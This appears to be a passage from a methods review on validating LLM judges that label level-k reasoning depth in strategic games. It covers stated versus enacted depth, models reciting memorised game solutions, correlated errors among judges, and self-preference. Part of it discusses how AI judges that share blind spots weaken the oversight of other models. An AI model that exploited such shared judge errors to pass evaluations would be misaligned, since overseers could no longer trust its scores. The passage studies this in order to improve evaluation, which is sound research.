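Agreement is also fairly easy to achieve here. By the time the model acts, its trace usually contains the opponent's action and the best reply, so the model only has to submit that reply. The result shows that models carry out the decision they have just written down, but not how deeply they would choose to reason, because the prompt set the depth.

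### When the model has to infer the level

Without a description of the opponent, the model had to work out the opponent's level from the 30 past actions. A parameter, λ, controlled how closely those actions followed that level. The probability of each action was proportional to exp(λũ), where ũ is the action's payoff, rescaled from 0 for the worst action to 1 for the best. In the modified 11–20 game, a level-1 opponent chooses 68 in about three of the 30 actions when λ = 1, and in about 29 when λ = 10.

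At λ = 1 and λ = 3, the stated and enacted depths did not match at any target depth. At λ = 10, they were close to each other and to the target, except at target depths 1 and 10. But the share of correct actions ranged from over 80 percent in the modified 11–20 game to under 3 percent in the Nash demand game. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that inferring levels from past play reduces accuracy sharply and unevenly.

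Part of this breakdown seems to come from the scoring. An action counted as correct if it was the best response to the opponent's most likely action. But the model saw a mixture of actions, and the best response to a mixture can differ. In the all-pay auction, a level-1 opponent at λ = 10 bids 1 about 67 percent of the time, 2 about 22 percent and 3 about 7 percent. Against this opponent, a bid of 2 earns 7.4 on average and a bid of 3 earns 8.1, but only the bid of 2 counted as correct. In the Nash demand game, the reply that counted as correct against a level-1 opponent was to demand 18, which earns 5.9 on average, while demanding 15 earns 10.5.

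The published rules and the formula for the histories make it possible to calculate how a player would have scored by always choosing the action with the highest average payoff at λ = 10:

| Game | Payoff-maximising player | Four subject models |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 80% | 80.5 to 90.5% |
| All-pay auction | 10% | 10.0 to 18.0% |
| Nash demand | 0% | 0.5 to 2.5% |
| Ring 11–20 | 44% | 55.0 to 65.6% |

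This player would do about as badly as the models in the all-pay auction and the Nash demand game. In the auction, it would also be within one level of the target 90 percent of the time, compared with 77.5 to 89.5 percent of trials for the models. It matches the models less closely in Ring 11–20, where they seem to have responded to the most common action more often than a payoff-maximiser would. The low scores therefore do not show that the models failed to recognise the opponent's level, because the models may have recognised it and then sensibly allowed for the variation.

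The same calculation helps to explain why the two depths differed at the ends of the scale. At target depth 10 in the modified 11–20 game, the correct action was 50. The models identified the opponent's level almost perfectly but chose 70, an enacted depth of 0, in 64 of 80 trials. The opponent chooses 52 only about 76 percent of the time, so choosing 50 earns about 68 on average, while choosing 70 guarantees 70. This offers another explanation for what Zhang and Sarkar describe as falling back to the level-0 default. Judged only by their choice of 70, the models would have been classed as players who do not reason about others at all, although their traces showed that they had understood the opponent.

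At target depth 1, the error is in the opposite direction. The level-0 opponent now chose at random, whereas the prompts in the other condition had described it as always taking a particular action. Zhang and Sarkar say the models went several steps too deep. But in the all-pay auction, the best bid against a random opponent is 10, because it nearly always wins. Choosing that bid takes a single best response, yet the program would record an enacted depth of 10.

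In both cases, the stated depth may be right and the enacted depth misleading. Separating the levels in a game's sequence does not prevent this when the player is uncertain what the opponent will do, because the best response to a mixture of actions may match the action of a quite different level. Zhang and Sarkar partly allow for this by also measuring whether the submitted action is the best response to the full range of actions described as likely in the trace. This suits uncertain play better than comparing two depths, but the judge must extract the range and the program must turn words such as "usually" into probabilities.

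Exclusions may also have made the depths look closer than they were. In the Nash demand game, demanding 10, half of the prize, is an obvious choice and often the best one, but it matches no level. Any trial that ended with that demand would have been excluded from the comparison.

### A field that requires interpretation

In one non-numeric field, the judge records whether the trace describes the opponent as reasoning about the writer's own choice, as in "the opponent expects me to choose 60". Zhang and Sarkar call this explicit mentalizing, and it is the part of their study closest to theory of mind. Because the judge has to decide whether a passage qualifies, this label has the same weaknesses as any other LLM judge's label, and no action or calculation can confirm it.

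Across all the trials with past actions, the models chose correctly more often when the judge found mentalizing. The last column follows from the other three:

| Model | Traces with mentalizing | Correct with it | Correct without it | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6.0% | 40.3% | 19.3% | 20.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 28.3% | 29.6% | 12.4% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39.3% | 20.6% | 15.7% | 17.6% |
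| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 65.7% | 21.4% | 10.4% | 17.6% |

Zhang and Sarkar write that mentalizing substantially improves performance and that the better models do more of it. The second claim does not fit their figures, since Sonnet 4.6 mentalizes least and has the highest overall score. The claim that mentalizing improves performance is causal, but it is based on a correlation. A clear history may make a model more likely both to discuss the opponent's thinking and to choose correctly, and the table doesn't separate clear histories from noisy ones.

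The program calls this field "spurious_recursion" in these trials because nothing in the prompt said the opponent was reasoning about anyone. A label that began as a sign of unfounded reasoning was later treated as evidence of theory of mind. The same sentence could fit either description, so the judge's answer cannot show which is right.

### Traces that go deeper than the choice

The prompt fixed the depth in Zhang and Sarkar's first condition. In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) also let models choose the depth themselves, in a beauty contest with unusual numbers. Eleven players chose a number from 1,250 to 8,761, and the target was 90 percent of the average. The prompt asked for a numbered list of reasoning steps, each with its own choice, and then a final decision, so a program could compare the steps with the decision without a judge.

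Some models regularly reasoned past the number they chose. The table covers five of the eight models, with 100 trials each:

| Model | Most common level of the choice | Average steps written | Traces that continued past the chosen number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 3 | 4.2 | 37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 5.6 | 28% |
| OpenAI o3 | 3 | 3.9 | 21% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 | 3.3 | 1.4% |
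| OpenAI o3-mini | 9 | 3.1 | 0% |

In one trace, the thinking version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned down to 3,285 and then went back to 3,650 because it expected most people to stop earlier. A judge that reports the highest level mentioned would label this trace one level deeper than its action. The trace includes the reason for going back, so the gap is not an inconsistency. Zhang and Sarkar's method would handle the trace correctly if the judge extracted the final expectation instead of the last number in the chain.

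o3-mini shows the opposite gap. Its most common choice corresponded to level 9, but it wrote only about three steps of reasoning. It may have jumped directly towards the equilibrium, which would make its choice look much deeper than the reasoning behind it.

The published examples also show why extracting numbers is safer than extracting level names. Claude labels 3,650 as level 3 in one trace and level 2 in another. Starting from the midpoint of the range, about 5,005, three reductions of 10 percent give 3,649, so 3,650 is the level-3 choice. A judge that copied the model's level names would have given the same choice two different labels.

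To test the models on a game they could not have read about, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli wrote a six-by-six table of payoffs with no story attached. Level-0 players choose at random. The row player's best responses for levels 1 to 6 are C, B, D, E, F and A, and after that they alternate between F and A. The game separates six levels of reasoning, but a choice of F could mean level 5, 7 or 9. Their conclusion that models can reason at any depth they are given is therefore hard to verify from actions alone.

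They also searched 500 traces per model from the original 11–20 game for words linked to particular strategies. At the game's equilibrium, players choose at random among the numbers from 15 to 20. Of the 345 DeepSeek R1 traces that contained the word "Nash", 96 percent ended with a choice in that range. Of the 466 DeepSeek-V3 traces that contained it, 22 percent did. A judge that treated the word as a sign of sophisticated reasoning would therefore have misread most of DeepSeek-V3's traces.

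The level at which a model played depended on its opponent. In a beauty contest with a fraction of two thirds, the thinking version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet most often played at level 2 against humans, level 4 against other language models, and the equilibrium against experts. As in Jin's experiment with people, a low level often reflected what the player believed about others. All eight models are older than those in Zhang and Sarkar's study, and the method assumes that the written steps are faithful to the model's reasoning. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli found that asking for the steps had a mild but consistent effect on the depth of the choices.

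### When models do not act on their beliefs

Other experiments have found a much weaker link between what models believe and what they do. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated matrix games, a form of poker and a game of hidden identities. They asked each model what it believed about hidden facts, such as an opponent's card or strategy, and trained simple statistical models, called probes, to predict the same facts from the model's internal activity.

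In four of five comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the models' own reports. The models often failed to choose the best action given either their reported beliefs or the beliefs the probes recovered. Acting optimally on the recovered beliefs would have raised their payoffs in about 95 percent of games.

The difference from Zhang and Sarkar's results probably comes largely from how each study obtained the beliefs and actions. In the matrix games, the researchers told the model to reply with only the letter of its action and asked about its beliefs separately. In Zhang and Sarkar's games, the model wrote down what it expected and then acted with that text still in its context. Sobotka and colleagues found that beliefs written into the prompt influenced a model's actions more than its internal beliefs did, though they did not consistently lead to better play. The models and games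 also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how beliefs and actions were obtained. Still, a judge's label for an explanation obtained separately, before or after the game, may predict the action much less well than a label for the trace that led up to it.

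## Shared training data and the problem of circular evidence

Language models learn from large collections of text that overlap heavily. A judge and its subject have probably learned from many of the same books, papers and websites, and so have any two judges. If they agree because of a shared source, their agreement is not independent evidence. This is the problem of circularity, and the argument behind it runs as follows:

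1. The judge and the subject model learned from many of the same texts, including accounts of level-k reasoning and of the games that measure it.
2. From those texts, a subject can learn to write what a deep reasoner would write without working out what the other player will do.
3. From the same texts, a judge can learn to treat that wording as a sign of depth.
4. The judge will then give a high label to a recital as well as to real reasoning, and other judges with similar training will do the same.
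5. A high label is therefore weak evidence of deep reasoning, even when several judges agree on it.

Steps 2 and 3 are claims about how models behave, so they need evidence. If they are true, even correct labels lose value, because a label supports a claim about depth only if the judge would have given a different label had the reasoning been missing.

An invented case shows how much can go wrong. Of 100 traces from one game, 60 reason at level 2. The other 40 only recite. They describe level-1 and level-2 players in textbook terms and then pick a number for an unrelated reason, so a codebook that labels the level used for the choice puts them at level 0. Two judges label the 60 correctly but mistake the same 30 recitals for level 2:

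| | Reasons at level 2 | Only recites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both judges return level 2** | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| **Both judges return level 0** | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The judges never disagree, so their Cohen's kappa is 1, yet each is right on only 70 traces. Each judge's kappa against the correct labels is 0.29. A researcher who had only the judges' labels would report that 90 percent of the traces show level 2 reasoning, when the true share is 60 percent.

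The second judge adds no information here. Before labelling, the chance that a given trace shows level-2 reasoning is 60 percent. A level-2 label from the first judge raises it to 67 percent (60 of 90), and the same label from the second does not change it. If the second judge had also mistaken 30 recitals for level-2 reasoning, but independently of the first, both would have mistaken the same 22 or 23 recitals on average, and two level-2 labels would have raised the chance to 73 percent.

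Any reader would fail to recognize some reasoning as recited. If a model gives the textbook explanation and then submits the textbook number, its trace has a stated depth of 2, regardless of its computed depth.

Shared training could produce misleading agreement in three ways. The subject may repeat a theory that both models learned in training, both may make the same mistakes, or the judge may give higher ratings to text like its own. A remedy for one can leave the others in place. For example, choosing a judge from a different company may reduce its bias toward similar text, but not the effect of a textbook that every company's models were trained on.

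### Reciting a familiar game

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, a May 2026 paper, argues that in some games a language model produces its strategy by retrieving and recombining training text, without computing a solution from the payoffs. To test this, researchers change a familiar game so that the remembered answer no longer works.

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replaced familiar games with tables of random payoffs, without names or stories, and asked Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, to find an equilibrium. An answer counted as a success if neither player could gain much by changing strategy, and the model had four attempts at each game. It had solved every textbook game, but it succeeded on only 34 percent of random games with two options per player, 18 percent with three and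 2 percent with five. Adding three solved examples to the prompt lowered the success rate on two-option games to 10 percent.

Random games can be harder as well as less familiar, so the drop does not measure recall alone. But difficulty is a poor explanation for the drop on two-option games, because a simple rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is best succeeded on 72 percent of them, more than twice the model's rate. The model could also learn the task, succeeding on 61 percent of five-option games after training on solved random games with two or three options.

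*Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results for larger models. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025. Renaming the actions in a prisoner's dilemma without changing the payoffs had little effect on how the stronger models played, but it made Mistral Large less consistent. The models had more trouble with rock-paper-scissors when paper beating rock counted triple.

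In the usual game, the equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time. With the triple stake, it is to play scissors 60 percent of the time and rock and paper 20 percent each. Against that mixture, every option averages zero. Rock, for instance, loses 3 points to paper 20 percent of the time and wins 1 point against scissors 60 percent of the time. Many models stayed close to equal thirds, and an opponent who always played paper against them would gain about two thirds of a point per round. A trace that defends equal thirds as the way to stay unpredictable would sound strategic, and a judge that relied only on the usual game might agree with it.

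But a failure in a changed game does not always come from memory. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, on games including an ultimatum game over 100 points. In the changed version, a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points, so the best policy was to reject any offer below 40. Only R1-Distill, the only model trained specifically for reasoning, did this reliably.

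Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, even though rejecting them would have earned it 40. People are usually said to reject offers below about a third of the total, which is close to the model's boundary, so memory is a plausible explanation. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even one of 10 points, so it followed neither the payoffs nor the human pattern. Bin Tareaf separately asked the models whether they recognised the games, and their answers predicted none of the behaviour measured.

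Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, who had models count their own nested beliefs in another 2025 paper, ran the nearest test to level-k in *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (2025). They disguised the two-player beauty contest by moving its range from 0–100 to 100–200. Claude Haiku 3.5 named a permitted number more often than the larger Claude Sonnet 3.7. They suggest that the larger model may be more prone to overfitting, here meaning reliance on patterns from the familiar version.

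They also subtracted 100 from each number and checked whether the models had played as they did in the original range. This comparison is flawed because moving the range changes the game. Two thirds of the new midpoint, 150, is 100, so one step of the usual reasoning reaches the lowest permitted number. After the subtraction, a correct level-1 choice appears as 0 instead of 33, so a model that had adapted perfectly would seem to have failed.

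Trencsenyi and colleagues' results in the original range are better evidence that the model was repeating learned answers. In one setup, many runs of Haiku chose 33 or 22, which are the level-1 and level-2 choices for a large group, not for two players. A sample of the reasoning suggested that the prompt had led the model to use textbook game theory. Haiku appears to have used the answers to a better-known game, although they say that confirming this would take a closer analysis of the texts.

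These studies make step 2 of the argument plausible for small or older models. The newer models in Zhang and Sarkar's study did well in Ring 11–20, whose jumping sequence was in no textbook, so recitation cannot explain all strategic play. Step 3 has much less support, because all four experiments tested players and none had a judge label the depth of a recited trace. The closest case is the example in Rocca and colleagues' prompt that gives the top label for a phrase the player's instructions had already supplied.

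### Whether level-k is common in training text

Researchers disagree about how much models learn about level-k in training, before anyone gives them a codebook. Zhang and Sarkar "reasonably assume" that the training data includes decades of published results from the standard games, so they built a new game and changed the numbers in the 11–20 game so that the published solution would no longer be the best. Çelebi and Penczynski describe level-k as a technical idea from one field, "unlikely to be prevalent in pre-training corpora".

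Neither pair searched a training corpus, and both could be right. Accounts of the beauty contest, with its well-known guesses of 33 and 22, appear in textbooks and popular articles. Jury experiment messages labeled with levels are much rarer. A model could have memorized the beauty contest numbers and still lack a consistent standard for what makes an unfamiliar message level 2.

The judges' poor accuracy with one line of instructions does not show that they lacked knowledge of level-k theory, so it is not clear support for Çelebi and Penczynski. The instruction to classify a player's "level of strategic thinking" does not mention level-k, so a judge could know the theory and not realise that it applies. Without the codebook's rules, even a judge that did apply it would have to guess what counts as level 0 among jurors who have each seen a coloured ball, and whether to label the highest level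 mentioned or the level used, as would a human expert on level-k.

High accuracy with a codebook doesn't settle the question either, because the codebook could be supplying the theory or triggering recall of it from training. A more direct test would have a judge without a codebook label two sets of texts with the same logical structure, one from the standard beauty contest and one from an unfamiliar game. Much more accurate labels on the beauty contest texts would suggest that the judge relies on familiarity with that game rather than a grasp of the concept.

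The risk of circularity depends on how common the theory is in training text. If Çelebi and Penczynski are right that it is uncommon, a judge takes its idea of a level mainly from the codebook, and researchers can write one that excludes recitals of the theory. If it is common, the codebook has to override associations the judge already has, such as one between the phrase "level-2 player" and the label 2. The answer may also change, since later models are trained on papers about language models playing these games.

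### Mistakes that models share

Two judges can also agree because they make the same errors, even when no model has recited memorized text. The evidence that such shared errors are common comes from studies of exam questions, sentence pairs, essays and chatbot replies. None of these studies measured labels of reasoning depth, so they can't show how common shared errors are in this task.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from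 different companies.

They then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. For example, suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a weaker model answers 60 of those 80 correctly and no others. Both are wrong on the remaining 20. If they give the same wrong answer on 12 of these, the judge marks 72 of the weaker model's answers as correct instead of 60. A model that answered 90 questions correctly would lose marks wherever it was right and the judge was wrong.

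A judge of depth reads an argument instead of comparing answers with a key, so these figures do not apply directly, but similar errors are possible. A judge that cannot track more than three nested steps would underrate a trace with five, and a second judge with the same limit would confirm the label. The risk is greatest when the subject is stronger than the judge, which can easily happen when a researcher chooses a cheap model to label the traces of an expensive one.

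Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without giving the judges the correct answers. They also measured how similar each judge was to each model, using a separate set of multiple-choice answers to the same questions. Their similarity measure resembles kappa but calculates chance agreement from the two models' accuracies.

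The correlation between this similarity and the judge's score averaged 0.84. Part of it arises because accurate models both resemble capable judges and deserve high scores. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B had scored lower than Llama-3.1-70B, with 41 percent against 51 percent.

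The models in both studies are old, but in each study the more capable models made more similar errors, so there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear with newer judges.

### How much nine judges are worth

If errors overlap, a panel of judges contains less information than its size suggests. The loss can be calculated. Suppose that the errors of n judges all have the same variance, σ², and that the correlation between any two judges' errors is r. The variance of the panel's average error is then

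(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average error of m independent judges has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would be as precise as the panel:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

When r is 0, m equals n, and when r is 1, m is 1 regardless of the number of judges. The two judges who mislabeled the same 30 recitals are an example of the second case.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated r for nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the most common answer among 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

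9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18

independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind would help little. Eighteen would be worth about 2.35, and no number could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8 percent. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. They all gave the same label on 319 pairs, and 29 of those labels were wrong. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

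Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings, because the sample deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. Kohli adjusted for the amount of human disagreement, which explained only a small part of the gap. But such a rough adjustment cannot show that the human majority was right on every contested pair.

Researchers should not apply the figure of 2.18 to depth labels, because nobody has published a comparable correlation for them. If r were 0.1, nine judges would be worth five independent ones. Researchers also cannot calculate r from the judges' labels alone, because they have to know which labels are wrong. In the invented case, the two judges would agree just as perfectly if all 100 labels were correct.

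### A shared reluctance to give top levels

Level-k labels are ordered, and judges can share a tendency to use one part of the scale. The most relevant evidence comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which reports tests from September and October 2026. It compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted label and write no explanation. The tests used seven sets of texts that people had rated on ordered scales, including essays, chatbot replies and dialogues. On all seven, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

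On essays by people learning English, agreement among the judges was at least a third higher than their agreement with the human raters, whichever decision model was included. For the group that included Jev, weighted kappa, which penalises larger disagreements more heavily, was 0.38 among the judges and 0.18 between the judges and the raters. In the human labels, 36.3 percent of the ratings were at levels 4 and 5, the top of the scale. Jev was run in two ways, and neither version of it, nor any of the three language models, put more than 4.2 percent there.

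If judges of reasoning depth behaved like this, they would agree in labeling some level-3 and level-4 traces as level 2. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that models rarely reason beyond level 2, because the judges failed to recognize the deeper reasoning.

Reluctance to give top levels is one possible cause, but Rao and Callison-Burch also suggest that the raters followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions, that the judges read the criteria too literally, or that similar training gave the judges similar habits. They cannot separate these explanations with their data. Rounding also contributed. Nearly half of the human essay ratings averaged halfway between two levels, and the researchers rounded them up, so an essay that received a 3 and a 4 counted as a 4. When they rounded down instead, the Decider's shortfall of almost half a level on the essays disappeared.

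The Decider also shows that the pattern isn't universal. Used one way, it exactly matched the essay labels 51.0 percent of the time, about as often as individual raters matched the average of the others (51.4 percent).

A different kind of judge added little independence, however. When Jev made its most confident errors on the seven sets, the three language models had given the same wrong label 96.0 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8 percent of these errors.

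### Judges that favour their own kind

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own writing more highly than other readers do. A related bias, preference leakage, can arise when a subject model has been trained on text or labels produced by the judge or a closely related model. The subject may then have learned patterns typical of the judge's output, and the judge may rate those patterns more highly.

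Excluding the judge from the set of subjects removes direct self-preference, but the judge may still favour models similar to itself. In the study by Goel and colleagues, judges gave higher scores to models that made choices similar to their own, whether or not they came from the same family. Kim and colleagues found that scores were most inflated for models from the judge's own company. Both results could occur without the judge recognising or preferring a style. A judge that shares a subject's false belief will accept the answer that follows from it, however the subject words it. Shared errors and a preference for familiar wording can both inflate scores, but they need different remedies. Rewriting all the traces in a uniform style could reduce the preference but would not remove the shared errors.

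The Decider shows how hard it can be to trace such links. It is a further-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, and its published training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol to label part of the data. GPT-5.6 Luna is one of the judges in the comparison. A researcher who saw Luna and the Decider agree might count this as two separate judgments from different companies' models, although the Decider was partly trained on labels from Luna's sibling model. The Decider's developer disclosed this, but the training data of the other judges is not public.

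There is little evidence on favouritism in depth labels. Mittal's two judges showed no sign of favouring their own notes, but that covers only two models and 141 short notes. Zhang and Sarkar's judge came from the same company as one of their four subject models, and Rocca and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as both judge and subject. A judge may give a related model higher labels because that model reasoned more deeply, rather than because of bias. Researchers can check this on exam questions using the correct answers, but they usually have nothing to check depth labels against.

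The judge's task also affects the scope for favouritism. A judge that only copies the numbers from a trace has fewer chances to reward a familiar style than one that decides whether the reasoning is sophisticated.

### Two replies to the argument

Shared knowledge also makes a judge competent. A judge that knew nothing about strategic reasoning would label badly, and a teacher who learned from the same textbook as a student can still notice when the student repeats a formula without understanding it. A shared source is a problem only if the judge often accepts recitals. In the invented case, the judges accepted 30 of 40 recitals. If they had accepted only two, 60 of 62 level-2 labels (97 percent) would have been right, even if both judges had made the same two mistakes.

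The reply therefore turns the argument into a question about error rates, which researchers can measure, but it doesn't show that those rates are low. The tests of changed games suggest that a model can learn a theory well and still apply it where it doesn't fit, and a judge could do the same.

Another reply is that agreement between human coders is not fully independent either, because research assistants learn the level-k model from the same codebook. Kohli measured human annotators in the same way as the nine judges and found that they were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three sets of sentences. The annotators also shared errors, but far fewer than the models did. Coders who train together may share more errors than these annotators did.

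In most experiments with people, the coder knows the theory but the player does not. Trencsenyi and colleagues, for example, used human data from first-year undergraduates and assumed that these students had no background in game theory. When such a student writes that others will say 33 and that 22 is therefore better, she has probably worked it out herself. The same sentence from a language model is weaker evidence, because the model's training data very likely contained it.

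The difference shrinks when the players are experts. The same data include experts recruited at academic conferences on decision-making, who played the two-player beauty contest. Only 37.7 percent of them chose 0, which cannot lose, compared with 11.9 percent of the students. Most of the experts evidently did not work out the two-player game, and some may have relied on their memory of the many-player version. A game theorist coding their explanations would face much the same problem as an LLM judge.

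### Evidence from outside the circle

Evidence breaks the circle if it would come out differently when the judge was wrong, whatever the judge and subject have learned. The usual checks differ greatly in this respect:

| Check | Effect on the circle | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running the same judge again | None | The same training lies behind both labels |
| Adding judges or changing the company | Partial | Errors overlap across companies |
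| Combining the votes more cleverly | Slight | No formula can restore information that the votes lack |
| Comparing with human coders | Substantial | Their errors overlap less, but they use the same theory |
| Using traces whose correct label follows from the rules | Breaks it for those traces | The label does not depend on anyone's impression of depth |

Even a few human labels can reveal errors that LLM judges share. If two judges mislabelled the same 30 of 100 traces, a coder who read 20 of the 100 at random and labelled them correctly would have less than a one in a thousand chance of missing every error. Adding a hundred judges with the same blind spot would not reveal any of the errors. The coder must be able to recognise a recital, though, and this is easier when checking each step against the rules of the game than when looking for the theory's vocabulary.

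One of Bin Tareaf's changed games suggests a direct test of judges. It is a version of the 11–20 game that pays the bonus for exceeding the other player's request instead of undercutting it. Take this invented trace:

> A basic player asks for 20. A smarter one asks for 19 to undercut that, and an even smarter one asks for 18 to undercut 19. I ask for 18.

Under the original rules, it is level 2. Under the changed rules, undercutting earns no bonus and the best response to 20 is 20, so the trace contains no best response at all. A codebook that requires one would put it at level 0. Giving a judge the same words with each set of rules would show whether its label depends on the payoffs or only on the familiar sequence. (A codebook could also give credit for the attempt, as the reasoning of a player who misread the rules, but it would have to say so.)

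Researchers can also keep the argument and change the wording. Bin Tareaf's own study shows why this matters. In one game, pairs of players tried to settle on a common name. Most of the models agreed almost at once, which Bin Tareaf first took as a sign that they had retrieved a known result. But every player had seen the same ten names in the same order. When each received its own random order, five models that had needed 50 interactions, the fewest the test could detect, needed 75 to 129. Part of the quick agreement had come from the shared list. Judges could likewise be agreeing because of a phrase such as "level-2 player". If their labels change when a plain description replaces the phrase, they were responding to the wording.

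*GENSTRAT*, a framework from May 2026, generates card games from adjustable rules, so that researchers can test models on games that no training text contains. It also includes exact equilibria for 27 games, which show how far a model is from perfect play. Good play in new games is evidence that a model can compute a strategy, and this evidence does not depend on a judge. But it does not test the judge, which could give the same high label to a model that solved a new game and to one that recited the solution to an old game. To test the judge, researchers have to compare its labels for the two.

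A game also stays new only for a while. Ring 11–20 and its full sequence of best responses became public in August 2026, so models trained after that may have learned them. Drawing new payoffs for each study would avoid this, as long as someone checks that different reasoning levels still lead to different actions.

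## How to validate a judge of reasoning depth

A judge can match human coders, other judges and the subject's actions and still label a recited argument as a deep one. A validation study therefore needs several checks, each aimed at a different error:

| Step | Error it detects |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the target and the counting rule | Labellers measure different things |
| 2. Have experts double-code real traces | The codebook is unclear, or the judge misses particular levels |
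| 3. Test the judge on traces written to a known depth | Labels follow vocabulary, length or the final action instead of the argument |
| 4. Repeat runs and compare judges | Labels are unstable or depend on one judge's habits |
| 5. Estimate error rates for each subject model and correct the results | The judge's errors look like differences between models |

The order matters, because an error rate means little if the experts who supplied the labels disagreed about what a level is.

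### The target and the counting rule

Enacted depth seldom needs a judge, since code can compute it from the action in a game where each level leads to a different action. For stated depth, the codebook must specify whether the label is the highest level mentioned, the minimum level the text requires or the level used for the choice. Two people can test a draft codebook by labeling a dozen traces for which these rules give different answers, such as one where the model works out the level-2 request and then rejects it. If they agree about what a trace contains but give it different levels, the problem is in the codebook.

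Nakamura and colleagues recommend a similar trial on a small random sample before testing any model. The traces in the trial can't be reused for validation, because the researcher has already fitted the wording to them. Traces used to improve the judge's prompt can't be reused either. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, observes that software for building judges rarely separates the traces used to improve the prompt from those used for validation.

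Some traces support two labels under any rule. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) prove that when raters must choose one option, their choices reveal which labels they found defensible only if there is an option for every combination of labels. With four levels there are 15 combinations, 10 of which are single levels or unbroken ranges such as "1 or 2". Recording a lower and an upper bound, as Wang and colleagues' coders did, covers those 10.

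Forced choices can also make agreement look lower than it is. Suppose that 30 of 100 traces support both level 1 and level 2, and the coders and the judge all recognise this. If the coders choose the lower label and the judge chooses the higher, their labels match on at most 70 traces, even if they interpret all 100 the same way.

Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial models, all now old, on 11 rating tasks. For toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's single choices. When the comparison counted every label raters would accept, Mistral Small did best, and Claude's decisions were 30 percent less consistent with the human ones than Mistral's were. But the original raters had each given only one label, so the researchers had to assume which others they would have accepted, and the size of the effect depends on that assumption. For new studies, the researchers recommend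 asking raters for every label they would accept, then comparing, for each label, the share of raters who include it with the share of the judge's repeated runs that do.

### Double-coding real traces

Two experts should label a random sample of traces from every subject model, without seeing the model's name, the submitted action or each other's labels. They should record their labels before any discussion, because labels agreed on afterwards don't show how often experts differ. Traces they still dispute after discussion should stay in the data with both labels, because dropping them would make the judge look more reliable than it is.

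Levels are ordered, so the usual measure of agreement is weighted kappa, which penalises distant misses more:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Here oᵢⱼ is the share of traces that the first labeller puts at level i and the second puts at level j. The share expected by chance, eᵢⱼ, is the share of traces the first labeller puts at level i times the share the second puts at level j. Disagreements of one, two and three levels have weights of 1, 4 and 9.

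Squaring the distance can give similar total penalties to judges that make very different errors. Two hypothetical judges each label the same 100 traces, 25 at each level from 1 to 4. Judge A puts every trace one level too high, for a total penalty of 100. Judge B is right on 90 traces but puts ten level-1 traces at level 4, for a total penalty of 90.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 90% |
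| Basic kappa | −0.23 | 0.87 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Average error in levels | +1.0 | +0.3 |

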